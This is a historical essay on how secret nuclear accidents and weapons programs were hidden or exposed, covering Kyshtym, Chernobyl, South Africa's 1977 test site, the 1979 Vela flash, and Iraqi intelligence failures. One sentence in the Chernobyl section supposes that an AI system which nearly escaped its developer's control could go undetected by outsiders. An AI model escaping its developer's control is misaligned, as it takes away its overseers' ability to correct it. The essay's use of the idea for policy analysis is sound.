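The rest of the evidence came from Soviet scientific journals. In 1958 a former professor had invited Medvedev to join a secret institute that would study the effects of the accident. He declined because he would have had to accept censorship, but he knew the names of colleagues who joined. Their names disappeared from the journals until the late 1960s, when they reappeared on papers about "experimental" contamination of lakes, animals and forests in unnamed places. The species described in the papers helped Medvedev locate the sites. The contamination was far too heavy and widespread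 for any responsible scientist to have caused it on purpose. One supposed experiment had killed stands of mature trees and done more damage on their windward side. Soviet researchers had reported such a study at a conference in Geneva in 1971, in a session chaired by Sir John Hill, and nobody asked a question about it.

Medvedev did this using published papers in a library, without satellites or secret files. He knew enough about radiation biology and Soviet science to see that the papers made no sense as experiments. Oak Ridge National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, repeated the analysis with more than 150 Soviet papers and agreed in 1979 that a vast area was contaminated.

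The CIA released its own reports because an American citizens' group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, requested them under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency released 14 items in November 1977, three of which were press reports. The group accused the CIA of hiding the accident for nearly 20 years, and the agency declined to comment on the documents it was still withholding, according to NZPA's *C.I.A. accused of hiding news of Soviet N-disaster*.

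Even then, some American scientists rejected the explanation. Soran and Stillman of Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory, studied the question for the Department of Energy. They accepted that land near Kyshtym was contaminated but blamed years of sloppy practice: radioactive water in the river, acid rain from a smokestack, and dust from a waste pond. They considered an explosion of ammonium nitrate in dried-out waste, which was close to the truth, but thought "a series of relatively minor incidents, embellished by rumor" more likely. They reasoned largely from the American plutonium plant at Hanford, which was a poor guide to what could explode at Mayak because Mayak had used an acetate process that Western plants never adopted. CIA analysts had made a similar mistake when they expected a Soviet germ weapons range to look like an American one.

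Moscow admitted the explosion in June 1989 (*Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident*, Los Angeles Times). *Soviet nuclear disasters* (2019) concludes from Soviet records released later that Medvedev was much closer to the truth than the Los Alamos scientists, though his figure of hundreds of deaths remains unproven.

### Why Washington kept quiet

People have offered three explanations for the American silence: weak evidence, the protection of sources, and concern for the nuclear industry. The documents best support weak evidence. An official at the Energy Research and Development Administration wrote in February 1977 that there had been several rumor-like reports, all very vague. In December 1976 the CIA's photo analysts searched for a waste site in the wrong place, near Blagoveshchensk, a town west of the Urals that officials had taken from Medvedev's account, and found nothing. Kyshtym lies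 east of the mountains. A CIA report of January 1977 suggested that the empty zone might be where the Soviets had tested a 20-megaton bomb on a mock city populated by goats and sheep. Rabl writes that informants and aerial photographs had given the agency a clear picture by 1960, but he cites no document, and the released papers suggest otherwise.

The CIA did come to accept that a serious accident had happened, so doubt is not the whole explanation. In 1978 its expert advisers proposed publishing an unclassified account. *The Kyshtym Nuclear Accident* (1978), a secret CIA reply to the director, advised against it. The memorandum dismissed most of the agency's own reports as exaggeration or "whimsical" hearsay and called an explosion of stored waste "a scientifically incredible event," but it treated the accident itself as real.

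When the CIA withheld 15 documents in 1977, it invoked for all of them an exemption that covers intelligence sources and methods, as well as such things as the names and numbers of its staff. Protecting sources may have been the reason for saying nothing in 1958, but this is an inference, since no released paper from before 1976 discusses publication. Informants may well have had relatives in the Soviet Union to protect. But the visitors to Brussels were repeating what they described as common knowledge, and Washington could have mentioned such a rumor without identifying anyone.

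Rabl favors the third explanation, that the CIA kept quiet to protect the young nuclear industry and spare the government awkward questions about Hanford. The motive is plausible because Hanford stored its own high-level waste in underground steel tanks, and the Department of Energy told Congress in January 1978 that it could not conceive of a credible accident in which such waste exploded. In the 1978 memorandum, officials warned that the CIA might "get caught in the middle" of the intense debate over nuclear safety and waste storage. The account that the agency would have published also denied that waste had exploded, which would have suited the industry. But the memorandum was written a year after the files came out, and it is evidence only that officials wanted to keep the CIA out of a quarrel. Nobody has produced a document showing that they kept quiet for the industry's sake between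 1957 and 1976.

Asking Moscow privately did not help either. In 1978, American officials on a nuclear safety exchange brought their Soviet hosts a newspaper article about the accident, and the hosts replied that they knew nothing of such incidents.

### Three days in April 1986

At 1:23 a.m. on April 26, 1986, a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in northern Ukraine. The next afternoon the authorities evacuated Pripyat, the neighboring town of nearly 50,000 people. Two days after the accident, they had still made no public announcement (Marples 1986).

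On Monday morning, April 28, a worker's contaminated shoes set off a radiation alarm at Forsmark, a nuclear plant on Sweden's east coast more than 1,000 kilometers from Chernobyl. The staff suspected their own reactors but found no leak, and radioactivity was turning up elsewhere in Sweden too. The mixture of isotopes pointed to a damaged reactor, and the winds had come from the Soviet Union. When Swedish diplomats asked in Moscow, Soviet officials denied that there had been an accident. At about nine that evening, the state news agency TASS announced in a few sentences that an accident had damaged a reactor at Chernobyl. The announcement came almost 68 hours after the explosion, but only about 12 hours after the alarm at Forsmark.

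The United States learned of the Chernobyl accident from TASS, the Soviet news agency. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Satellites Keep Watch on Reactor*, a Pentagon spokesman admitted this to reporters, and CIA analysts searched their files for pictures of the plant only afterward. The satellites collected far more images than anyone could examine, and analysts had little reason to check a civilian power station. For the same reason, they had taken more than a year to notice a huge radar station that the Soviets were building at Krasnoyarsk.

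Once analysts knew where to look, the images showed collapsed roof beams and debris scattered around the reactor, and Washington could judge how bad the explosion had been. The images were much less useful for counting victims. American officials put casualties at ten times the Soviet figures of two dead and 197 injured. The Soviet death toll was about right at that point, and 28 more plant workers and firefighters died of radiation sickness over the following months.

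Washington's best pictures were detailed images that a KH-11 spy satellite supplied on April 29, but it kept them secret and the public heard only what officials chose to announce, according to *Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Accident, Detection and Monitoring*. Civilian satellites provided pictures that anyone could see. Landsat 5, an American land-mapping satellite, recorded the reactor's heat the same day, according to USGS's *Landsat Played Role in Confirming 1986 Chernobyl Disaster*. ABC News used images from the French satellite SPOT, which NOVA's *Spy Photos* calls the first time a news organization had independently confirmed a major story with commercial satellite pictures. All these pictures came after Moscow had admitted the accident, and they made it harder to play down.

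### Why fallout abroad forced an admission

Sweden had strong reasons to disclose the Chernobyl fallout, which had landed on its own soil, and its government had to tell people whether their milk was safe. It had no informant to protect, because the evidence came from ordinary instruments at a power station. Other countries could take the same measurements, and more of them did as the reactor went on releasing radioactivity for ten days. Moscow could not deny the accident for long, and no other government could have kept it secret for Moscow. After the Kyshtym accident in 1957, the evidence abroad consisted of stories told by travelers and émigrés, which any government that heard them could keep to itself.

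Other differences mattered too. Chernobyl was a civilian plant with a known location, while Mayak was at the center of the Soviet bomb program. By 1986 Gorbachev was in power and had promised more openness than his predecessors had allowed, although his government also stayed silent until the Swedes asked.

Even a large accident can remain hidden. The Kyshtym explosion ruined a large area, but the fallout landed on Soviet territory, as did the anthrax that escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979. If a little of the Kyshtym fallout had drifted abroad, foreign scientists might still have missed it among the debris from several countries' atmospheric nuclear tests at the time. An accident exposes itself only if something crosses the border and people on the other side can recognize it and trace it back. An AI system that attacked foreign computers might meet these conditions, but one that nearly escaped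 its developer's control would not.

After Chernobyl, governments agreed on the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which requires a state to report an accident if radioactivity has crossed or may cross a border and could endanger another country. The requirement would not cover another accident like Kyshtym, where all the fallout stayed inside the country.

Fallout does not reveal why an accident happened. By July 1986 the Politburo knew that the Chernobyl reactor's design was partly to blame, according to documents that Svetlana Savranskaya of the National Security Archive published in 2020 and *Hidden Cold War History* reposted. The following month, Soviet delegates told an international meeting in Vienna that the operators were mainly at fault. More than a dozen reactors of the same type were in service at the time.

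## South Africa's nuclear test site, 1977

In August 1977, the Soviet Union found that South Africa was preparing an underground nuclear test, told the United States, and went public within days. This case fits the argument that rivals would expose a dangerous project better than any other historical case. The United States checked the Soviet claim with its own satellites, and other governments put pressure on South Africa. South Africa dropped the test but then built six bombs in secret.

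No inspectors had access to South Africa's pilot plant at Valindaba, near Pretoria, which could enrich uranium for bombs. The country had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so a nuclear test would not have violated it. But apartheid, the white minority government's system of racial segregation, had made South Africa a pariah, and much of Africa would have seen a South African bomb as a threat.

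### Three weeks in August

A Soviet spy satellite discovered the site around the beginning of August. It was at Vastrap, in a remote part of the Kalahari Desert south of the border with Botswana, where the South Africans had drilled two shafts 750 feet deep. These details come from British government files described in History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR*.

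Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to President Jimmy Carter asking for "energetic efforts" to stop a new nuclear power from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). Moscow also approached Britain, France and West Germany. On August 8, the state news agency TASS published the accusation.

Christopher (1977), the acting secretary of state, told Carter that same day that the United States had no evidence of a test site in the Kalahari or anywhere else in South Africa. Two days later he sent the White House a draft reply to Brezhnev, *Response to Soviet Message on South Africa* (1977), requesting the site's coordinates, size and layout, and objecting that Moscow had released a statement to the press while raising such a serious matter.

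By August 13, American officials had changed their minds. Farley (1977), in *The South African Nuclear Test Issue*, told Christopher that South Africa had probably built an underground test facility, as the Soviets claimed. On August 15, Carter privately told Brezhnev that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet report.

Farley wanted to demand an immediate inspection, preferably with France, South Africa's main nuclear supplier. If South Africa refused, the United States would end all nuclear cooperation with it. Time was short because a United Nations conference against apartheid would open in Lagos, Nigeria, on August 22, and the South Africans might disguise the site. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance put the proposal to the French foreign minister in a telegram, the State Department's *South African Nuclear Test Issue* (1977). He suggested adding to the inspection a country with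 no commercial interest in South Africa's nuclear industry, such as Canada, to make the findings more credible.

The demand for an inspection lasted less than a week. On August 19, Vance told his diplomats that the United States would take South Africa's word for now, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to Multiple Diplomatic Posts* (1977). He asked for three assurances: that South Africa neither had nor intended to develop nuclear explosives, that the Kalahari facility was not a test site, and that there would be no nuclear tests in South Africa. The next day, a senior South African official indicated by telephone that these would be no problem.

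Carter discussed the site at a press conference on August 23 and called on South Africa to accept international safeguards, according to the Wilson Center's *Telegram from South African Embassy in the US* (1977). Three days later, the South African foreign ministry sent its embassies a denial that contained all three assurances.

### What Washington had known

American intelligence already suspected that South Africa was interested in a bomb. Christopher's memorandum of August 8 mentioned a December 1976 report about experiments next to the Valindaba plant. Such experiments bring together enough uranium or plutonium to start a chain reaction, and they can help with weapons design. Christopher also knew that the plant could supply a small weapons program. But he had no evidence that South Africa had moved from research to production, and he did not know about the shafts.

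The British files suggest that the Americans already had similar satellite pictures but did not mention them to London until after Brezhnev wrote. Christopher's denial could still be true if the pictures were among the many that analysts had no time to study. The CIA has censored the passages of Farley's memorandum that might explain the source of the American evidence, so it is unclear whether it came from old photographs or new ones taken after the Soviet warning.

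Dieter Gerhardt, a South African naval officer, was spying for Soviet military intelligence at the time and may have told Moscow where to look. The Americans did not catch him until 1983. The American and British papers from August 1977 do not show whether he was the source, and Brezhnev did not say in his message how Moscow knew. An American intelligence official quoted in Papers Past's *S.A. action eases East-West strain*, a newspaper report from that month, credited improvements in Soviet satellite photography.

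Although the United States had excellent satellites, the Soviet tip was valuable because it identified which part of the desert to examine. The American confirmation was equally valuable to Moscow, because Western governments had good reason to distrust a TASS story about a Western-leaning country and took it seriously once Washington had checked it.

France and Britain added pressure on South Africa but little independent evidence. When the French protested to Pretoria, they cited evidence from the United States. The British did not plan to mention any evidence and wanted to qualify the accusation with the words "if true." The State Department told its London embassy to point out that Britain had received the American interpretation of the data and that this counted as having evidence. Four governments were now accusing South Africa, but they relied on two sets of observations, one Soviet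 and one American.

### Why Moscow went public

The Soviet Union lost very little by publicizing its finding. Everyone knew it had spy satellites, and it could accuse South Africa without releasing a photograph. The Americans did learn something about the quality of Soviet cameras, but South Africa could not have stopped the satellites from flying over. Moscow also had no good relations with Pretoria to protect.

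The accusation was useful propaganda. Two weeks before the Lagos conference, where the West was already on the defensive over apartheid, TASS claimed that the United States, other NATO members and Israel had helped South Africa toward a bomb. Brezhnev also sent the conference a message, which the United Nations (1977) circulated to its members.

But the Soviet Union probably had other motives besides propaganda. It generally opposed the spread of nuclear weapons, and it had asked Washington to act as well as attacking Washington in the press. In March 1978 it sent Carter a second warning about South Africa, this time privately. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* reproduces this warning and the American reply, which described the exchanges since August as constructive.

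The United States soon had its own evidence but was much more reluctant to publish it. Officials drafted a speech for the Lagos conference in case South Africa had not given its assurances in time. They explained in the State Department's *Contingency Statement on South African Nuclear Program for Lagos Conference* (1977) that they had deliberately left out any mention of American intelligence, though they offered an optional sentence about evidence from "national technical means." They also wanted to keep the matter out of the UN Security Council, at least until they had tried their own approach. Washington needed South Africa's cooperation in negotiations over Rhodesia and Namibia. It had also sold South Africa nuclear equipment, so a scandal could damage its own reputation.

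The two superpowers therefore responded differently to similar evidence, largely because of their relations with South Africa. Moscow could embarrass its main rival by exposing a third country. This limits how far the case supports the argument, which requires a state to expose its rival's own project. A rival can also retaliate in ways that South Africa could not.

### A canceled test and six bombs

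South Africa did not explode a device in the Kalahari. Publicity was part of the reason, because it gave Washington a deadline and made inaction embarrassing. Farley warned that other governments were looking to the United States for early action and might go to the Security Council if it hesitated. But much of the pressure was applied privately by countries that supplied South Africa's nuclear industry and so had leverage that TASS lacked. Carter's ambassador warned the South African foreign minister that a detonation would have "most serious consequences" for relations between the two countries.

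The exposure may also have prevented less than it seemed to. South African officials later said that they had planned a "cold" test in 1977, a trial of the device and instruments without a highly enriched uranium core, because they had not yet made enough of the uranium. If so, the Soviet Union interrupted preparations for a nuclear test that was not about to happen. American officials had also seen no sign in August that an explosion was imminent.

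Christopher saw how little the United States had obtained. In *South African Nuclear Issue* (1977), a State Department memorandum to Carter dated August 22, he wrote that the purpose of the site remained unresolved and that South Africa was still "poised on the weapons threshold." It could break its word and explode a device at very short notice. Even joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty would not have opened the Kalahari site to inspectors, because South Africa had declared no nuclear material there. Christopher also feared that other countries would take this as a precedent for building test sites, or even bombs, as long as they stopped short of an explosion.

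South Africa continued its denials, and in June 1978 one of its generals, Lemmer, gave American envoys an innocent explanation for the site. According to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in South Africa*, technical experts found that his explanation did not fit the site's visible features, which still looked most like preparations for a nuclear test. The experts were not sure that Lemmer was describing the same place.

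Outsiders found the rest of the program much harder to follow than the shafts. In its March 1978 warning, Moscow claimed that South Africa was still developing nuclear weapons, equipping one test site, building a second, and constructing a reactor to make plutonium for bombs. The Americans replied that they had no information about a second site or such a reactor, and no grounds to conclude that South Africa was breaking its promises. The Soviets were right that the weapons program was continuing, which was the most important point, but they were apparently wrong about the reactor. South Africa's bombs used enriched uranium, and no plutonium production reactor has ever come to light. The Americans were right to doubt the details, but they trusted South Africa's promises too much.

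About a month later, American intelligence agencies admitted in *South Africa's Nuclear Options and Decisionmaking Structures* that they were "still far from certain what the South Africans are up to," despite a major effort to collect technical data. Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the South African Bomb* credits them with one accurate forecast from 1977, that outsiders could delay a South African bomb but not prevent it.

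South Africa built six nuclear weapons during the 1980s and was working on a seventh when the government decided to end the program and destroy them. President F. W. de Klerk revealed this in 1993, after the weapons were gone. South Africa had given up its desert test site, which satellites could easily photograph, but continued to enrich uranium and assemble bombs indoors.

Washington's suspicions did not lead to a second exposure. The Los Angeles Times' *S. Africa A-Arms Program Since '70s Told* (1990) reported that, as late as September 1990, the U.S. government had never publicly said it believed South Africa could make nuclear weapons. Declassified CIA documents, however, described an active weapons program dating to at least the mid-1970s.

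### The double flash of 1979

Two years after the Kalahari affair, an American satellite detected what looked like a nuclear explosion near southern Africa. The United States had built its Vela satellites to watch for nuclear tests, including tests in the atmosphere, which a 1963 treaty had banned. At about 00:53 Greenwich time on September 22, 1979, two light sensors on Vela 6911 recorded a double flash.

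A nuclear explosion in the air produces this pattern because the fireball shines brightly, a shock wave of hot, opaque air briefly hides it, and then it shines through again for longer. The sensors did not take pictures, so they could not show where the light came from. The possible area included the South Atlantic, part of the Indian Ocean and southern Africa. According to a British file, *Pages 40-41 from FCO 105259* (2023), the United States told other governments that the readings were consistent with a low-yield test but inconclusive, and asked them for any evidence of unusual activity.

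A panel of scientists working for the CIA concluded in October that the satellite had probably detected a nuclear test (Burr and Cohen, 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*). Another panel, appointed by the White House, disagreed in mid-1980. Its doubts arose from a mismatch between the two sensors' readings during the second flash (Wright and De Geer, 2017, *The 22 September 1979 Vela Incident*). A distant explosion should register consistently on both sensors, but something close to the satellite might appear brighter to one than to the other. The panel thought it more likely that a small meteoroid had hit the satellite and knocked loose debris that reflected sunlight.

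The panel had other reasons for caution. The satellite was old, and American aircraft that sampled the air found no fallout. A New Zealand laboratory reported some, but this turned out to be a false alarm.

Many American officials and scientists still thought the panel was wrong, according to documents that the National Security Archive (2006) published. Some of their evidence came from underwater microphones. Sublette (2001), in *Report on the 1979 Vela Incident*, writes that the sound data pointed to a spot in the Indian Ocean near South Africa's Prince Edward Island. Wright and De Geer later compared the flash with modern research on dust and high-speed impacts and found it consistent with a nuclear explosion. In 2018 they added an analysis of the underwater sounds and of radioactive iodine, possibly from fallout, in the thyroids of Australian sheep. The evidence now favors a nuclear test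 but does not prove that one took place.

If the flash was a nuclear test, it is also uncertain who carried it out. A study by American intelligence agencies, summarized by the Wilson Center, considered South Africa, Israel, India and Pakistan, as well as a joint test by South Africa and Israel. The National Security Council had told the agencies to assume the flash was a nuclear explosion, so the study could not settle whether it was one. Many later writers suspect Israel, perhaps with South African help, but nobody has produced direct proof.

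The Carter administration had strong reasons to leave the question open. If Israel was responsible, Carter would have had to break Washington's usual discretion about the Israeli nuclear program and its reactor at Dimona, and consider punishing an ally months after brokering its peace treaty with Egypt. If South Africa was responsible, he would have faced demands for sanctions while he still needed its help over Rhodesia. He was also asking the Senate to approve the SALT II arms treaty with Moscow, and opponents could have used a test that American intelligence could detect but not attribute to argue that such treaties were impossible to verify.

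Jack Varona, a senior official at the Defense Intelligence Agency, called the White House panel's report a whitewash. The administration did have motives for one, but they do not prove his charge, because the mismatch between the sensors was a real scientific problem. The motives do help explain why the administration could accept an ambiguous answer. In 1977 it had faced a public Soviet accusation and a site that both superpowers could photograph. In 1979 the main evidence was a brief signal from its own satellite, and no rival government published evidence contradicting the panel.

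Carter was less cautious in private than his government was in public. In February 1980 he wrote in his diary, which he published in 2010, that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb in the ocean off southern Africa.

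## Iraq, 1981–2003

Before the Gulf War of 1991, intelligence services missed most of Iraq's large nuclear weapons program. The memory of that mistake contributed to the opposite one before the American-led invasion of 2003, when they reported nuclear, biological and chemical weapons work that had stopped years earlier. Between the wars, international inspectors spent more than seven years inside Iraq and learned much that spying from outside had missed.

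### After Osirak

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor at Tuwaitha, Iraq's main nuclear research center. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it kept accepting IAEA inspections at Tuwaitha after the raid, but it put its main effort into a uranium enrichment program that it did not declare.

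Historians disagree about how far the raid caused this change. The *Case Study* by the WMD Commission, which President George W. Bush appointed to explain the later intelligence failure, dates the formal enrichment program to soon after Iraq went to war with Iran in 1980. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, a historian who interviewed Iraqi scientists, argues that the raid turned a hesitant effort into a determined one. Either way, Iraq became harder to watch. Osirak had been a distinctive building with a foreign supplier and regular inspections, whereas the enrichment work was spread across sites that looked like ordinary factories.

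Iraq's largest effort used electromagnetic separation. In a machine called a calutron, an electric field accelerates charged uranium atoms and a magnet bends their path into a half circle. The path's radius grows with the square root of the atom's mass, so it is about 0.6 percent larger for uranium-238 than for uranium-235, the lighter isotope used in bombs. With a one-meter radius, the two streams land just over a centimeter apart, in separate collectors.

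The Manhattan Project used calutrons to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. The United States then abandoned the method because it used enormous amounts of electricity for a small yield, and published many of the technical details. Western analysts did not expect anyone to revive it. Export controls concentrated on newer methods, and Iraq made many of the calutron parts itself. Iraq's main calutron plant, at Tarmiya, had no security fence of its own, and its power lines ran underground, so satellite photographs did not show two features analysts expected of such a plant.

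Iraq still needed some foreign equipment. The New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991) reports that outsiders learned only after the war of foreign-made calutron parts and machines for winding large magnets. German engineers also helped Iraq with gas centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning uranium gas at high speed. Evidence of the program therefore existed in supplier countries, but no intelligence service combined it. In November 1990, American agencies judged that Iraq probably would not have a bomb until the late 1990s, because they had not detected a formal, coordinated program.

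### Two targets and more than twenty sites

On January 16, 1991, the day before the air war began, the American target list contained two nuclear sites. According to the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors eventually uncovered more than 20, 16 of which they described as "main facilities."

The comparison slightly exaggerates what intelligence had missed, since a bombing list need not include every site that analysts suspect. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), an audit for Congress, explains that planners classified each target by its main activity, so an air base with one chemical weapons bunker might not count as a chemical site. But GAO also found that American intelligence had missed some nuclear, biological and chemical facilities. Sometimes it knew about a building but misunderstood its purpose. The Pentagon did not bomb the Furat centrifuge site because it thought the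 site was a general industrial facility, its spokesman told reporters (Los Angeles Times, 1991).

The ceasefire terms obliged Iraq to declare its forbidden weapons and give them up. The IAEA took charge of nuclear inspections, and a new United Nations Special Commission, UNSCOM, handled chemical and biological weapons and missiles. Iraq lied at first, declaring in April 1991 that it had no prohibited nuclear materials. Eight days later it admitted only to what the IAEA already knew about and to a peaceful research program. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* takes this account from David Kay, who led several of the inspections.

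Several kinds of evidence exposed Iraq's enrichment work. An Iraqi defector told the Americans about the calutrons. Swabs from Tuwaitha picked up uranium particles that did not match anything Iraq had declared. American satellites tracked large pieces of equipment as Iraqi crews moved them around, and a veteran of the wartime American program recognized calutron parts in photographs. In late June, inspectors reached a military base near Fallujah and photographed trucks driving away with the equipment while Iraqi guards fired over their heads. Within days, Iraq admitted that it had run large enrichment programs. In September, Kay's team seized papers in Baghdad that described work on the bomb itself, and Iraqi forces held the inspectors in a parking lot for four days to try to get the papers back.

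Intelligence from the defector and satellites showed inspectors where to go. The inspectors could then confirm what the intelligence suggested and report it to the Security Council, which had already forbidden the program. All of this was possible only because Iraq had just lost a war. Rival services with strong motives had watched the country for a decade without exposing the program by themselves. The WMD Commission quotes a later American assessment that the program went "far beyond" what any intelligence organization had estimated.

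### The Additional Protocol

The discovery also embarrassed the IAEA. Its inspectors had visited Tuwaitha regularly during the 1980s, while Iraqi scientists researched calutrons in parts of the site that the inspectors did not check.

The agency's governing board responded in 1992 by confirming that inspectors could ask to see undeclared sites and could use intelligence from member states if necessary. The IAEA then began a broader reform, and in 1997 the board approved the Additional Protocol, an agreement that each state can sign on top of its existing safeguards. A state that signs must describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, relevant research, factories that make centrifuge parts and every building on a nuclear site. Inspectors may visit many of these places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' for a building on a site they are already inspecting. They may also take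 swabs to look for traces of undeclared work.

These rules close the gap that Iraq had used at Tuwaitha. They would have been less certain to reveal Tarmiya, which Iraq would presumably have left off its list. The IAEA can ask to take samples at an undeclared location, but it first needs a reason to suspect that location. If the state cannot provide access, it may offer a nearby location instead. The protocol also gives inspectors much weaker powers than they had in Iraq after 1991.

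### Bacterial growth media and Hussein Kamel

Before the Gulf War, American agencies thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 liters of biological agents. Iraq later admitted to making 30,165 liters. For four years after the war, it acknowledged only a small research effort and told inspectors who visited Al Hakam, its main production plant, that the plant made animal feed.

UNSCOM discredited this story by studying trade records. In 1988, Iraq had imported large quantities of growth media, the nutrients in which laboratories grow bacteria. Early in 1995, inspectors confronted Iraqi officials with figures showing that these imports far exceeded what the country's small civilian biotechnology industry could have used. On July 1, Iraq admitted producing anthrax and botulinum toxin but denied putting them into weapons. The inspectors had thus established large-scale production before any senior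 defector helped them.

Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons industries, fled to Jordan that August. The Iraqi government then took inspectors to a chicken farm stacked with boxes of documents and blamed Kamel for hiding them. It admitted that it had armed 157 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It also revealed a crash plan from 1990 to make a nuclear bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA safeguards. The government disclosed much of this because it expected Kamel to talk, so his defection uncovered more than his own testimony did.

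Kamel also told UN interviewers that he had ordered the weapons destroyed in 1991. The UN kept this confidential, and *Newsweek* reported it only weeks before the 2003 invasion. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched the country after the invasion, concluded that his claim was essentially true. According to the WMD Commission, UNSCOM's inspections had proved more intrusive than Saddam expected, and he had told Kamel to get rid of the biological weapons secretly. The nuclear program had also ended in 1991. But Iraq lied about its past work for four more years, and because it had destroyed the weapons in secret, it could not easily prove that they were gone.

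In August 2002, Vice President Dick Cheney cited Kamel's defection as a reason to doubt that inspections could disarm Iraq. He did not mention Kamel's statement that Iraq had destroyed its weapons.

### The aluminum tubes

In October 2002, American agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, had biological and chemical weapons, and was making more. Most of the agencies based the nuclear judgment heavily on Iraq's purchase of aluminum tubes. They had learned in March 2001 that Iraq was seeking high-strength tubes, and obtained samples after authorities abroad seized a shipment.

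The CIA thought Iraq wanted the tubes for centrifuge rotors. The National Ground Intelligence Center, the Army's experts on conventional weapons, encouraged this view by advising that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies. The Department of Energy, which knew the most about enrichment, thought the tubes were too narrow and their walls too thick for good centrifuges, and that they were better suited to an Iraqi 81-millimeter rocket. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the IAEA agreed with the Energy Department.

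The doubters had very good evidence. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The Army's rocket analysts did not know this when they gave their opinion, although the Energy Department had published the dimensions a year earlier. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

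The number of tubes was also odd. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make enough uranium for one bomb a year, but it was seeking enough tubes for 100,000 to 150,000. The Energy Department pointed out that no country trying to get nuclear weapons had ever run a plant that large.

After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found that the tubes were for rockets. Analysts had wondered why a cheap rocket needed such precise parts. Some Iraqi engineers had tightened the specifications in the hope of making the rockets more accurate, and others wanted to look busy to a demanding boss. These motives did not fully explain the specifications, because Iraq was accepting lower-quality tubes from its own factories at the same time.

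The Energy Department was right about the tubes but still agreed that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program, citing other purchases and the reports of uranium from Africa. A department analyst later told the WMD Commission that the department "didn't want to come out before the war" and say that Iraq was not rebuilding it. Only the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented from the overall conclusion.

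### Curveball

The biological part of the estimate rested largely on one source, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He claimed to have worked on trucks and trailers that Iraq had converted into germ weapons plants. Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, identifies him as a German-run agent. The Germans gave the Americans almost 100 of his reports between January 2000 and September 2001, but did not let the Americans question him.

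His descriptions were detailed and technically plausible, and a mobile plant would have been a sensible way to avoid inspectors. On this basis, American agencies went from saying that Iraq could have biological weapons to saying with "high confidence" that it did.

Several people had doubts about Curveball. An American who met him in May 2000 noticed that he had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although his handlers had said he spoke none. In 2002 another foreign service wrote that some of his behavior was typical of fabricators, though it was inclined to believe much of his reporting. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route his trailers supposedly took, but analysts suggested the Iraqis had put up a temporary wall to fool the satellites.

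That autumn, a representative of the service handling Curveball told a CIA division chief over lunch that Curveball might be a fabricator, but added that the service would deny this if asked officially. The division chief's staff argued against relying on Curveball but lost to the CIA's weapons analysts, who knew his reports best. The warnings never reached Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used Curveball's claims in his speech to the UN Security Council on February 5, 2003. Senior CIA officials later gave conflicting accounts of who had told whom about the warnings.

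Three other sources each provided one report that seemed to support him. One later retracted his story. The Defense Intelligence Agency had declared another a fabricator in May 2002 but did not withdraw his report, which appeared in both the October estimate and Powell's speech.

Investigators in Iraq found that Curveball's employer had fired him in 1995, the year he said the secret program began. He claimed to have witnessed a fatal accident in 1998, but he was abroad at the time. Two captured trailers, which the CIA first took for biological weapons plants, were almost certainly for making hydrogen. The CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004 and withdrew his reports that May. It suspected he had lied to obtain asylum.

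Curveball also influenced judgments about chemical weapons. One senior analyst told the WMD Commission that he and others had been moving toward the view that Iraq had little chemical weapons work, but changed direction because they thought a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Satellite images of trucks at ammunition depots seemed to confirm this. But the United States had more than doubled its satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites, and the analysts did not know how much it had grown, so they may have mistaken some of the increase in images for an increase in activity.

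Britain also relied on the mobile laboratory reports. Lord Butler's official inquiry concluded in 2004 that they were seriously flawed. Sir John Chilcot's inquiry, which reported in 2016, described another British source who said that Iraq stored chemical agents in glass containers. Officials noticed that this resembled a scene in the film *The Rock*. MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, decided by February 2003 that the source had been lying, but did not tell the prime minister's office.

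### Uranium from Niger

In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign intelligence service told the CIA that Niger had agreed to sell Iraq 500 tons of yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. The deal would have suggested that Iraq was secretly enriching uranium again. The CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger, where a former prime minister denied knowing of any contract. But he recalled that in 1999 an Iraqi delegation had wanted to discuss "expanding commercial relations," which he had taken to mean uranium.

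Documents recording the supposed deal reached the American embassy in Rome in October 2002. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon doubted them, but the CIA did not examine them for months. On January 28, 2003, President Bush told Congress that the British government had learned that Iraq had recently sought uranium from Africa. The IAEA then received copies and immediately saw that they were forgeries, with false signatures, wrong official titles, and a meeting dated "Wednesday, July 7, 2000," which was a Friday. The CIA withdrew its reports in April.

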